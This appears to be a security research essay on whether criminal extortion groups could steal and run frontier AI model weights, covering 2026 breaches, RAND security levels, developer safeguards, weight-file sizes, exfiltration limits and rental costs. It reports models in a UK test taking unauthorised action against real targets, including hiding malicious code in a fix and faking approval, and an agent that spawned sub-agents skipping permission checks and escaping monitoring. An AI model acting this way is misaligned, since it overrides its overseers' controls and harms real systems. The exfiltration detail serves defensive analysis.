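Mistral AI's own account, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), describes how a worm, a self-spreading program, reached a developer's machine. The attackers then released tampered versions of the kits that customers' programmers use to connect to Mistral's models. The JavaScript versions did nothing harmful because they pointed to a file that did not exist. But whenever a program loaded the Python version on a Linux machine, it started a hidden process that collected passwords and keys. The Python version was online for about three hours on 12 May before it was removed.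 Mistral reported no impact on its wider infrastructure and closed its investigation on 14 May.

At about the same time, TeamPCP advertised a package of Mistral's internal files on a criminal forum. *Cyberattaque contre Mistral AI* (Durand, 2026) describes about 450 repositories totaling 5 GB. The asking price was $25,000 in cryptocurrency. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* adds that the group threatened to leak everything for free if nobody bought it within a week.

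Mistral admitted the intrusion but denied that the thieves had taken anything critical. Its advisory does not mention the 450 repositories. According to *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, the company said its core systems and user data were unaffected. The entry also lists training data as stolen, but it is an AI-generated summary, and the other accounts describe code.

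The five-gigabyte package almost certainly held no large model, though it had plenty of room for source code. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so even Mistral's first public model, with only about 7.3 billion weights, takes up nearly 15 GB, and frontier models are much larger.

TeamPCP's price was a thousandth of FulcrumSec's demand, or about $56 per repository. FulcrumSec asked a very rich victim for as much as it thought the victim might pay to prevent harm, while TeamPCP was offering the code to strangers on a forum, who could see at most a few samples and had no protection if the seller cheated them. A consultant quoted by Durand thought the price was aimed at opportunists who would read the code, copy it or search it for security holes, rather than at Mistral itself. The one-week deadline fits that reading, since the seller had reason to sell before the company replaced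 any passwords left in the code.

Mistral's code came up for sale again in September. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reports that the company denied a new intrusion and that the code on offer looked a lot like the code from May. If it was the same code, either nobody had bought it exclusively, or an exclusive buyer was reselling it. CD Projekt's code reappeared in much the same way.

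Stolen code can help a thief reach model weights. FulcrumSec says it first copied Novo Nordisk's code repositories, found passwords in them, and went on from there until it had the models. Durand says of Mistral that even minor repositories may contain keys, configuration files and scripts that reveal how a company runs its systems. An AI developer that loses its code has to assume the thieves are searching it for a way to the weights, and has to change every credential in it quickly.

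### The theft from Mercor

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade the examples that AI developers use in training. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In spring 2026, Mercor acknowledged an intrusion through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to many AI models. TeamPCP had inserted malicious code into the tool. Criminals using the name Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data, and Meta reportedly paused its work with the company.

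The theft was serious for the developers even though Mercor had none of their weights. A contractor's project files can show which skills a customer is trying to teach its next model, what kinds of experts it pays for, and how it wants them to score answers. Developers don't share this with each other. It is worth little to an ordinary criminal, but a competing AI company already has the chips and engineers to use it. In one way, this makes it easier to sell than Novo Nordisk's models, because the likely buyers would understand it immediately.

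The Mercor breach also shows that a frontier developer's secrets can end up on systems much less secure than its own. Mercor served several rival developers, so one break-in exposed information about each of them. Information from the theft helped outsiders gain access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model under restricted release. They used the model but did not copy its weights.

### The public record on frontier weights

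The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. This finding probably refers to leading developers, since thieves stole an image model from a small company, NovelAI, in 2022 and put it online. No theft of a frontier developer's weights appears to have become public in the year since the report's December 2025 cutoff.

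Several incidents in 2026 could be mistaken for the theft of an AI model. Tech Jack Solutions' *TeamPCP Monetizes Shai-Hulud Fallout* (2026), a security vendor's briefing, lists OpenAI's internal code repositories among the systems that the campaign against TanStack affected. That is weak evidence that the thieves got much from OpenAI, and code isn't weights. Despite its title, OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) covers distillation and an accidental code leak, neither of which involved a break-in or the loss of model weights. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation, meaning that they had used large networks of accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic also accidentally published about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error.

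How reassuring the lack of known thefts is depends on who the thief would be. A state that copied a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never find out, because the original would still be there and working. Developers who did find out would not always have to report it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires them to report stolen weights only when the theft leads to death or injury.

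Extortion groups can't stay quiet in the same way. They have to tell the victim in order to be paid, and when the victim refuses they usually go public. FulcrumSec went to a journalist two days after Novo Nordisk stopped replying. If a group like this had stolen frontier weights, the theft would probably have become public within weeks, unless the developer had paid at once or the group had skipped the ransom and sold the files privately. Both are possible, and a developer with a lot to lose might well pay quickly. But a criminal group would find it hard to keep such a theft secret for long, so the most likely explanation for the lack of public reports is that no extortion group has yet stolen frontier weights.

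## Could an extortion group reach a frontier developer's weights?

Extortion groups are good at getting into staff accounts, suppliers and source-code systems, but a well-run frontier developer keeps its weights behind separate defences. RAND thinks those defences need to reach security level 3 (SL3) to stop a serious criminal attempt. Developers' public commitments come close to that level, but not all reach it. A gang would probably have the best chance of stealing weights by recruiting an insider, finding a poorly protected copy, or using AI models that can do much of the hacking.

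### From a stolen login to the weights

Most break-ins start with a staff account, which gives the intruder access to that employee's email, chat, documents and internal tools. Intruders can also get in through suppliers. Some suppliers hold the developer's secrets on their own systems, as Mercor did, and others write software that runs on the developer's machines, as the TanStack project does. From either starting point, intruders tend to reach the source-code systems, because so many employees and automated tools need to use them.

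A developer keeps the weights on storage servers and loads them onto inference servers to answer users. The code that runs a model fetches the weights but doesn't contain them, so an intruder who copies the code still doesn't have the model. To fetch the weights, the intruder needs an identity that the storage system accepts, and few people at the company need one for their work. RAND points out that most work with a model doesn't require free access to the full weights. A developer can therefore have people use the model through software that passes questions in and answers out but offers no easy way to copy the weights.

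FulcrumSec faced no such barrier at Novo Nordisk, where the models seem to have been stored in the same sort of online account as everything else. At a company with separate systems, the same passwords might have given the group access only to the code.

A developer can't completely isolate its weights. Customers expect to use the models at any hour, so the inference servers must stay connected to the internet. Some automated programs need to read the weights, and a careless programmer may leave a program's access key in the code. Developers also use weights for training, research, internal tools and the public service, and sometimes on another organisation's computers. RAND warns that a single less secure copy can undo otherwise thorough protection.

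Criminals sometimes work their way into a company from an unlikely starting point. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

### What RAND thinks criminals can do

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 specialists, listed 38 attack methods, and estimated how likely a single operation in each attacker tier would be to succeed with each method. The estimates are scores from 1 to 5, which correspond to the ranges in this table.

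| Method | Lone professional (OC2) | Criminal syndicate or insider (OC3) | Leading state-backed group (OC4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Widening access once inside | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Using exposed passwords or keys | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using one unknown software flaw | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Tampering with code that the target builds on | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
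| Bribing an employee | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% |
| Finding a less secure copy of the data | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Drawing on a large stock of unknown flaws | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Defeating the physical security of hardware | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

These figures are RAND's estimates of the chance that an attack would bring a thief a step closer to the weights, not the chance of stealing them. RAND assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security (SL1). The figure of over 80% for tricking staff means that a gang would very probably fool someone at such a company into giving it a useful foothold. RAND also rated each tier by its best member at each method, so the figures overstate an average gang's chances.

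A theft takes several of these steps in a row. If it takes four and a gang has a 70% chance at each, which is typical of its better methods in the table, the theft succeeds about 24% of the time. If stronger defences cut the chance at each step to 30%, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. The true figures would be higher because the steps depend on one another and a gang can retry a step that fails. Many gangs can also try. If 30 of them each had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 26%.

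A syndicate differs most from a lone professional in its ability to bribe employees. RAND rates extorting an employee the same as bribing one, and members of the Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters alliance already use false emergency calls to send armed police to executives' homes. An engineer with access to weights would be an obvious target for the same treatment.

### The level RAND recommends

RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that worries about gangs recruiting its staff therefore needs SL3.

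At SL3, a developer stores weights centrally, on dedicated devices, and lets staff work with them only through software designed to make copying hard. Several people have to approve sensitive actions. Automated systems monitor for unusual behaviour, and the security team plants decoys to catch intruders. The developer also pays an elite outside team to attack it, with access to its designs and code, and the test covers attacks by dishonest employees. It needs two independent layers of security, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights. RAND asks for four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5.

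RAND's specialists mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the details of SL3, which some would have set slightly higher and others slightly lower. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to weights, while others thought so deep a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on how much data can leave a system that holds weights extremely useful, while others considered them both ineffective and harmful to normal work.

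### What the developers say they defend against

Anthropic is the most specific about criminals. It applies protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, lists cybercriminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies as the attackers these protections should stop. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of previously unknown flaws, and says that no frontier developer can currently stop them.

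Anthropic lists ten controls to protect its model weights. Two people must approve access to the weights, computers run only approved software, and staff with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The company also limits how fast data can leave its systems, which helps because the weight files are so large. Fake model weights, used as bait for intruders, are among the controls that Anthropic (2026) first set out as plans in October 2024. The public can't tell how well these controls work, because Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the published version without identifying which six.

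These protections resemble SL3 except in their coverage of insiders. RAND's criminal tier includes insiders with significant access, such as a senior member of the research team, whereas Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its standard in May 2025. Anthropic still has controls against ordinary insider risk, and its two-person rule means that a gang would also have to recruit or deceive a second employee. But Anthropic doesn't claim to protect against a gang that bribes a skilled engineer.

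Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve these protections, but it hasn't promised to reach SL4 on its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) only recommends SL4 for the whole industry, for models with more dangerous abilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. The lack of a commitment to SL4 matters more for theft by states than by extortion groups, since SL3 is the level meant to stop criminals.

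OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* lists access controls, hardened infrastructure, controls on outgoing data, monitoring, and programmes for threat intelligence and insider risk. These are the right kinds of defences for SL3, but an outsider can't tell from the list which attackers they would stop. OpenAI (2026) also published a governance framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU's code and California's law on frontier AI.

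The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for models that pass its danger thresholds for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. It reserved SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. By RAND's definitions, SL2 is one level too low to stop a determined gang. Google's actual security may well be better than this minimum, since it has decades of experience defending its systems against states.

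Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to state which attackers they intend to stop. They have to consider both insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, so they can't leave extortion groups out of their plans. They also agree to protect stored weights, harden the software that gives access to them, and report a serious security breach within five days of learning about it. The code doesn't prescribe a RAND level, so signatories have a lot of freedom to decide how much protection is enough.

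### How outsiders got to use Claude Mythos

In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained the use of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, the group relied on a worker at an Anthropic contractor who already had some access to the company's services. The group then guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming pattern for earlier models, which it had learned from the data stolen from Mercor.

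Developments Today's *Anthropic Reviews Reported Access to Restricted AI Model* adds that the group met on the chat service Discord and used bots to search GitHub for traces of unreleased models. The group reportedly had access from 7 April, the day Anthropic announced its programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations. The members used the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them.

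Anthropic later gave a slightly different account, which rud.is summarises. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that identifies a program as authorised to use the service. The key worked for Mythos Preview and other models for roughly two weeks. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and found that nobody had reached any weights or customer data. The two accounts probably describe the same incident. If so, the group may have got in with the key and used the leaked naming habits to work out which model to request.

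The group could send prompts to Mythos and read its answers until Anthropic cancelled its access. With a copy of the weights, it could have kept using the model indefinitely. To copy the weights, it would have had to break into different machines, where guessing the right name would not have been enough.

A more ambitious group could still have used two weeks of access to save the model's answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation that imitates some of the original's skills. By Anthropic's count, a successful attack of this kind needs roughly 10,000 saved conversations. RAND gives a criminal syndicate only a 20–40% chance of any success with distillation, and at most a 20% chance of reconstructing the weights themselves from a model's answers.

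The incident also shows how many people outside a developer can access its systems. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that roughly 50,000 people had access through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and that outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted them. An extortion group would have little trouble finding someone to bribe among that many contractors. That person could probably give the group use of a model, and perhaps some leaked plans, but would not normally have permission to read weights.

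### Does AI lift criminals to a higher tier?

RAND made its estimates in 2024, when a gang still needed skilled people for almost every stage of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has since shown that a model can do much of that work alone. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network.

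Those conditions favoured the attacker. A frontier developer has far stronger defences and relies heavily on its staff to notice and remove intruders. The result is good evidence that AI can break through a poorly protected network, but much weaker evidence about theft from a company with an active security team.

A later test by the same institute showed what a model might do outside a simulation. In July it ran one challenge 122 times with several models that had live internet access and reduced safeguards. In ten of the runs, according to rud.is, a model, usually Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised action against real targets. In the worst case, the model attempted an attack much like those TeamPCP makes money from. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by hiding it inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to fake approval for the change.

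Criminals don't get these models on the same terms. The public versions block many requests for help with hacking, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. A gang can try to trick a public model into helping, or use an open-weight model, which no developer monitors. One blogger, writing on rud.is, thinks GLM 5.3, a freely available Chinese model, is as capable as Mythos 5. Even if that is wrong by several months, a gang that waits will get a similar model without the safeguards.

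Some criminals already use AI heavily. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes financially motivated attackers who used Claude, and the company measures how much it helped them by speed, scale and depth. Anthropic is less worried about AI writing new exploits than about attackers using it throughout an operation, from choosing a target to sorting what they stole.

AI should move a lone professional further up RAND's scale than a large syndicate. RAND defines its tiers mainly by people, time and money, and a model that can do much of the skilled work gives one person some of the technical strength of a ten-person gang. It can't give a gang most of what sets a leading state group apart, such as legal protection, intercepted communications and trained spies. But one state advantage looks vulnerable, because AI is very good at finding software flaws. RAND gave criminal syndicates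 a 20–40% chance of drawing on a large stock of unknown flaws, against 60–80% for leading state groups.

Anthropic says it can stop criminals but not states armed with chains of new flaws. If criminals can produce such chains cheaply, they could have the same capability as those states, and a developer could meet its own standard and still lose its weights to a gang.

Defenders also have advantages. Frontier developers can use their strongest models before anyone else can, and may never release some of them. They can search all of their own code for flaws, while an outside attacker has to guess at much of it. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to Tom's Hardware. But a model can't fix a supplier's software that nobody has asked it to check, or stop an employee from being fooled, according to the same article. Extortion groups have usually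 gotten in through openings like these.

Developers' own use of AI also creates new risks. In one incident that Anthropic disclosed, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered these agents only because of the deletion. It thinks the deletion was a mistake and has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. An intruder who controlled such an agent and avoided causing damage might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

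The chance that any one gang could steal weights from a developer at SL3 (the p in the ledger) is currently probably no more than a few per cent. It could be several times higher at a developer whose actual defences are closer to SL2, and a gang can't easily tell from the outside how strong a developer's defences are. AI is likely to raise both figures over the next year, because attackers can adopt a new model in a day, while a developer may need months to separate its systems, reduce how many people have access and check its suppliers.

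## How large are the files, and could criminals move and run them?

The weights of the largest models take up between half a terabyte and several terabytes (TB). Extortion groups say they have already copied about that much data out of companies, and moving a terabyte takes hours or days at ordinary internet speeds. Size alone is a weak barrier, but it becomes a strong one when a developer limits and monitors the traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights. A group that stole a complete copy of a model like the largest open ones could probably run it for its own use for $60,000 to $110,000 a month, though selling access to it would be much harder.

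### How big a model's files are

The size of a model's files follows from a short formula:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters here are the same thing as weights. A byte is eight bits, so each weight takes two bytes at 16 bits, one at 8 bits and half at 4 bits. A model with one trillion parameters therefore needs 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits for each weight, which is called quantisation, shrinks the files and usually speeds the model up, but reduces its quality somewhat.

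Real file sizes are close to those given by the formula. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison measured the download at 958.52 gigabytes (GB), just under one byte per parameter (Willison, 2025, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*). Four months later Moonshot released a 4-bit version with the same number of parameters (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*), which by the formula should take about half the space.

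Kimi K3, which Moonshot published on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The model's documentation page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives its format as 4-bit. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up 1.4 TB. The actual download is 1.56 TB, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The extra 11% probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot keeps at higher precision, and from the scaling factors that this kind of 4-bit format needs.

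Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so the largest open-weight models are the best guide to the size of a stolen file. This table uses the formula to calculate file sizes for the largest open-weight models of 2026.

| Model | Weights published | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October | 816 billion | 1.6 TB | 0.8 TB | 0.4 TB |
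| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral AI) | October | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | November | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

The parameter counts for the first two come from *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model* (Free Press Journal, 2026) and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

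All of these models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Mistral Large 4 activates 49 billion of its trillion parameters, according to International Business Times' *Mistral Unveils Massive New AI Model* (2026), and Kimi K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a model faster and cheaper to run. It doesn't make the weights much easier to copy, because different tokens use different parts of the model and a thief needs all of them.

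Closed models could be larger than these. But Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 scored within a point of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed models of last summer, on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. The similar scores make it unlikely that those two models were ten times Kimi K3's size. Newer ones may well be several times bigger. A model with ten trillion parameters would take up 5 TB at 4 bits per parameter and 20 TB at 16, which is more than anyone is known to have stolen in the cases below.

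### What criminals already take

The thefts of code and AI assets described in earlier sections give a rough idea of how much data criminals handle. Thieves have reasons to exaggerate, so the table separates the amount they claimed to have stolen from the amount they published, which other people could download and check.

| Victim | Claimed by the thieves | Made public |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI, May 2026 | 5 GB | No known release |
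| Microsoft, March 2022 | About 37 GB | About 37 GB |
| Samsung, March 2022 | 190 GB | 190 GB |
| Electronic Arts, June 2021 | More than 780 GB | The full set, about 750 GB, probably in compressed form |
| Nvidia, February 2022 | 1 TB | A small part of it |
| Novo Nordisk, June 2026 | 1.3 TB | 264 GB, then about 1.05 TB by the group's own count |

Victims seldom help establish how much data was stolen. Novo Nordisk said only that it was aware of claims that someone had published data from its systems, according to Teiss' *FulcrumSec hacker group leaked over 250 GB of data*.

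The files stolen from Electronic Arts were larger than a one-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. The group that stole Novo Nordisk's data claims to have taken nearly as much as the size of Kimi K3, although 1.06 TB of it came from the company's AI accounts and much of that was datasets. Criminals have therefore handled files about the size of a 2026 open-weight model, but the evidence is good only for the Electronic Arts theft. There is less evidence of larger thefts, and none in the table is close to the 5.6 TB of a Kimi model at 16 bits.

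These thefts were also easy because the thieves copied from code repositories and from online accounts built for downloading large files, where a big transfer looks normal.

An extortion group can still threaten a victim with half of a customer database, but half of a model is close to worthless to anyone who wants to run it. The Kimi K3 download comes in 96 pieces, and the cloud company Lambda's customer guide makes the server wait until it has verified every one of them. A group that lost its access after copying 60 pieces would have no working model, though it could still use the pieces as proof of a break-in when it demanded a ransom.

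### How long the copying takes

A one-terabyte file is 8 trillion bits, and connection speeds are measured in bits per second. A one-gigabit connection, which is common in offices and slow for a data centre, moves a billion bits each second, so it would transfer the file in about 2.2 hours. At 100 megabits per second, a decent home connection, the transfer would take 22 hours. At 10 megabits per second, it would take about 9 days.

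| File | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at 4 bits (0.5 TB) | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 4.6 days |
| One trillion parameters at 8 bits (1 TB) | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9 days |
| Kimi K3 as published (1.56 TB) | 3.5 hours | 35 hours | 14 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits (5.6 TB) | 12 hours | 5.2 days | 52 days |

Real transfers run somewhat slower, because connections rarely sustain full speed for hours. A thief with an open path out of the network could still take any of these models over a long weekend at the fastest speed in the table, and most of them at the middle speed. FulcrumSec says it spent two and a half months inside Novo Nordisk's systems, which would be long enough for every transfer in the table.

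The size of the weights alone therefore does little to prevent theft. An ordinary external drive holds several terabytes, so an employee with the right access could in principle carry a model out of the building in a pocket. This is why RAND's recommendations focus heavily on the devices that hold the files and on who can access them.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

Developers can make stealing a model very slow by limiting how fast data can leave their servers. The servers that answer users' questions need to send out very little data. In Lambda's test of Kimi K3, one copy of the model produced a total of 298 tokens a second for all its users. A token is about four characters of English text, so this is roughly 1.2 kilobytes a second, or 100 megabytes a day. If the developer let that server send only as much as its answers require, copying out the model's 1.56 TB would take about 40 years.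 Formatting and encryption make real answers larger, but even with a limit ten times as high, copying would take about four years.

A limit on the data leaving a whole data centre is much looser, because it has to allow for answers to a great many customers. Companies that run models for the public often have to let hundreds of gigabytes in and out each day, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. If the limit on outgoing data were 500 GB a day and the model took up 1 TB, a thief who could use the entire allowance would need two days to copy it out, or 200 days if they used only 1% to avoid being noticed. A limit therefore gives more protection the closer it is applied to the individual server.

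Slow copying also gives the security team more chances to find the intruder. If, for illustration, the team has a 5% chance of noticing on any given day, the chance of being caught is less than 1% for a theft that takes two hours, nearly 40% for one that takes 9 days, and more than 99% for one that takes 100 days. The risk rises with time in the same way for any constant daily chance.

If a theft is very slow, the model may have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it, as Rinberg and colleagues point out. Moonshot published the successor to Kimi K3 just over three months after K3, so a thief who took 200 days to copy K3 would have ended up with an outdated model.

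Rinberg and colleagues show that a developer can check whether outgoing answers are ones the model would have given, which would make smuggling weights out in those answers much slower. However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026) found with small models that a thief could shrink weights far more than developers do for normal use, so a limit on outgoing data that looks safe for the full-size file may be too high.

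Limits on outgoing data work best on machines with one narrow job. But developers also have to move terabytes of weights from the training cluster to the servers that run the model, between data centres, and sometimes to a cloud company that offers the model to its own customers. A speed limit on those routes would interfere with ordinary work, so developers have to rely on approvals and on monitoring that can distinguish an authorised copy from a theft. This may be part of why RAND's specialists disagreed sharply about whether limits on outgoing data were useful at all.

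A developer that tightly limits outgoing traffic is a bad target for an extortion group, even after a successful break-in. The group would have to stay hidden in a closely watched system for weeks or months, as state intelligence services do. A gang might manage this, but it would have to pass up easier victims in the meantime. File size therefore greatly lowers the chance of a complete theft (p in the ledger) at a developer that controls its traffic, but hardly lowers it at one that leaves a copy in an ordinary online account.

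### What it takes to run a private copy

Once the group has copied the files out, it needs machines that can run them. To answer at a useful speed, a model needs all of its weights in the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly Nvidia's) that do the arithmetic, with some memory to spare for the conversations in progress. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a set of instructions for a widely used free program that runs models, estimates that Kimi K3 needs about 1,680 GB of accelerator memory, which rules out home computers. Even a 4-bit copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards, according to 问舟's article on a Chinese technology site, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026).

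Smaller models need less hardware. According to a Free Press Journal headline, Meta's Muse Spark Open is a model for Mac Studios, Apple's powerful desktop computers. At 4 bits per weight, it would take up only about 0.4 TB. If a developer's cheaper models are that size, a thief could run one at home.

The vLLM instructions for a model as large as Kimi K3 call for at least eight of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, and several servers for real customer traffic. Lambda used 16 slightly older B200 chips in two servers joined by a very fast link. Northflank (2026), a cloud hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for production use and has not published a minimum.

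Anyone can rent these chips by the hour. On 28 November 2026 the market price was $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The table below uses the B300 price for the first and last set-ups and the B200 price for the second.

| Set-up for Kimi K3 | Accelerators | Cost per hour | Cost per month, running non-stop |
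|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the vLLM instructions | 8 | $87 | About $63,000 |
| Lambda's test | 16 | $152 | About $111,000 |
| Moonshot's advice for production | 64 | $694 | About $507,000 |

These prices are inferred from market data, and a particular customer might pay more or less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual deals for the older H100 chip was $2.74 an hour, while the typical advertised price was $3.53. H100s would be cheaper, but a group would need more of them because each has less memory. vLLM also doesn't list them among the chips it has tested with Kimi K3.

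Chips have probably become easier to rent. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in late 2026, after years in which buyers took everything Nvidia could make. Rental rates have fallen unevenly, and the rate for the B200 rose 4.7% in the last week of November.

A group that wants the model only for its own use could run it eight hours a day on the smallest set-up for about $21,000 a month. Running it non-stop would cost $63,000 a month, about a sixth of the $400,000 median ransom among Coveware's recent cases, so a gang with a few successful extortions behind it could pay without much trouble. A closed model four times the size of Kimi K3 would cost roughly four times as much, or about $250,000 a month non-stop, which only the richer groups could afford for long. Some criminals would also cut the bill by using stolen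 computing power.

The group would get a decent amount of work for its money. Lambda's set-up handled 32 requests at once, each at about nine tokens a second. A 2,048-token answer (around 1,500 words) took about three and a half minutes, which is slow for a chat but usable for a program that works through a list of tasks overnight.

### Missing software and unfamiliar chips

The rental prices apply only if the group has software that can run the model, which it might not have for a stolen model. The weights are numbers in labelled blocks, and the program that runs the model has to use each block in the right calculations and in the right order. Every new design needs changes to that program.

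Running a model can take a lot of work even when the developer helps, as it did with Kimi K3. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use one method for relating the words in a text to each other and 24 use another, and the model picks 16 of its 896 experts for each token. According to Northflank, vLLM, a program for running models, added support for the new method on the day Moonshot released the weights, but users needed a special pre-release build. Lambda found that on its chips, the two servers running the model lock up when they first try to exchange data unless the operator sets several options correctly.

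A thief would have none of this help. The names and shapes of the blocks reveal some of the design, and RAND thinks an attacker might work out the rest from the weights. Engineers who know the field could probably get a fairly conventional model to produce sensible text in days or weeks. A model with a very different design might take much longer, and small mistakes would be hard to spot, because a slightly wrong program can still produce fluent but worse answers.

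Someone with only the weights would also have to learn by trial and error how to use the model properly. For example, Moonshot tells its customers that Kimi K3 needs to receive its own earlier reasoning back with each new message, because Moonshot trained it that way. The vLLM instructions warn that the model sometimes writes its requests to other programs in a format that its own software doesn't expect.

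Stolen source code would solve much of this, and the code for running the model may well be in the repositories that intruders usually reach first. Developers who protect their inference code less carefully than the weights therefore make stolen weights easier to use. AI will also make the job easier. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which Moonshot advertises as good at optimising the low-level programs that run on accelerators, and this is close to the skill a thief would lack.

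Some closed models run on chips that criminals can't easily get, such as the ones Google designs for itself. But weights are the same numbers on any hardware, and a thief can convert them for Nvidia chips. The converted model runs less efficiently, because the developer has usually arranged the calculations, and sometimes the number format, to suit its own chips. If the new chips don't handle that format well, the group has to use a larger one, which takes more memory, or a smaller one, which lowers quality. Moonshot says it chose Kimi K3's format so that the model would work on a broad range of hardware, but a company that doesn't plan to publish its weights has no reason to do the same.

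A small gang that is good at tricking help desks would probably fail at this stage or need to hire somebody. A group with a capable engineer and a few weeks would probably succeed with most models. These difficulties wouldn't help a developer much in a ransom negotiation, since a group can threaten to publish a model without running it.

### Selling a service

Renting out a stolen model to other criminals is a much worse business than using it privately, mainly because of the cost per customer. Lambda's set-up processed about 5.4 million tokens an hour, counting both users' input and the model's answers. At $152 an hour, that is about $28 per million tokens. RAND's estimate for running a model in 2024 was under $5 per million. Large developers cut costs by filling thousands of chips with requests from millions of customers, which a gang with two rented servers can't do.

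If the group signed up enough subscribers to keep Lambda's set-up busy, and each used the model 5% of the time, the 32 places would serve 640 people. Each would have to pay about $174 a month just to cover the chips. They would also face delays, since the slowest 1% of requests in Lambda's test waited 80 seconds for the first word of an answer. Better service needs more chips, and the 64 that Moonshot recommends would cost the group half a million dollars a month before it had earned anything.

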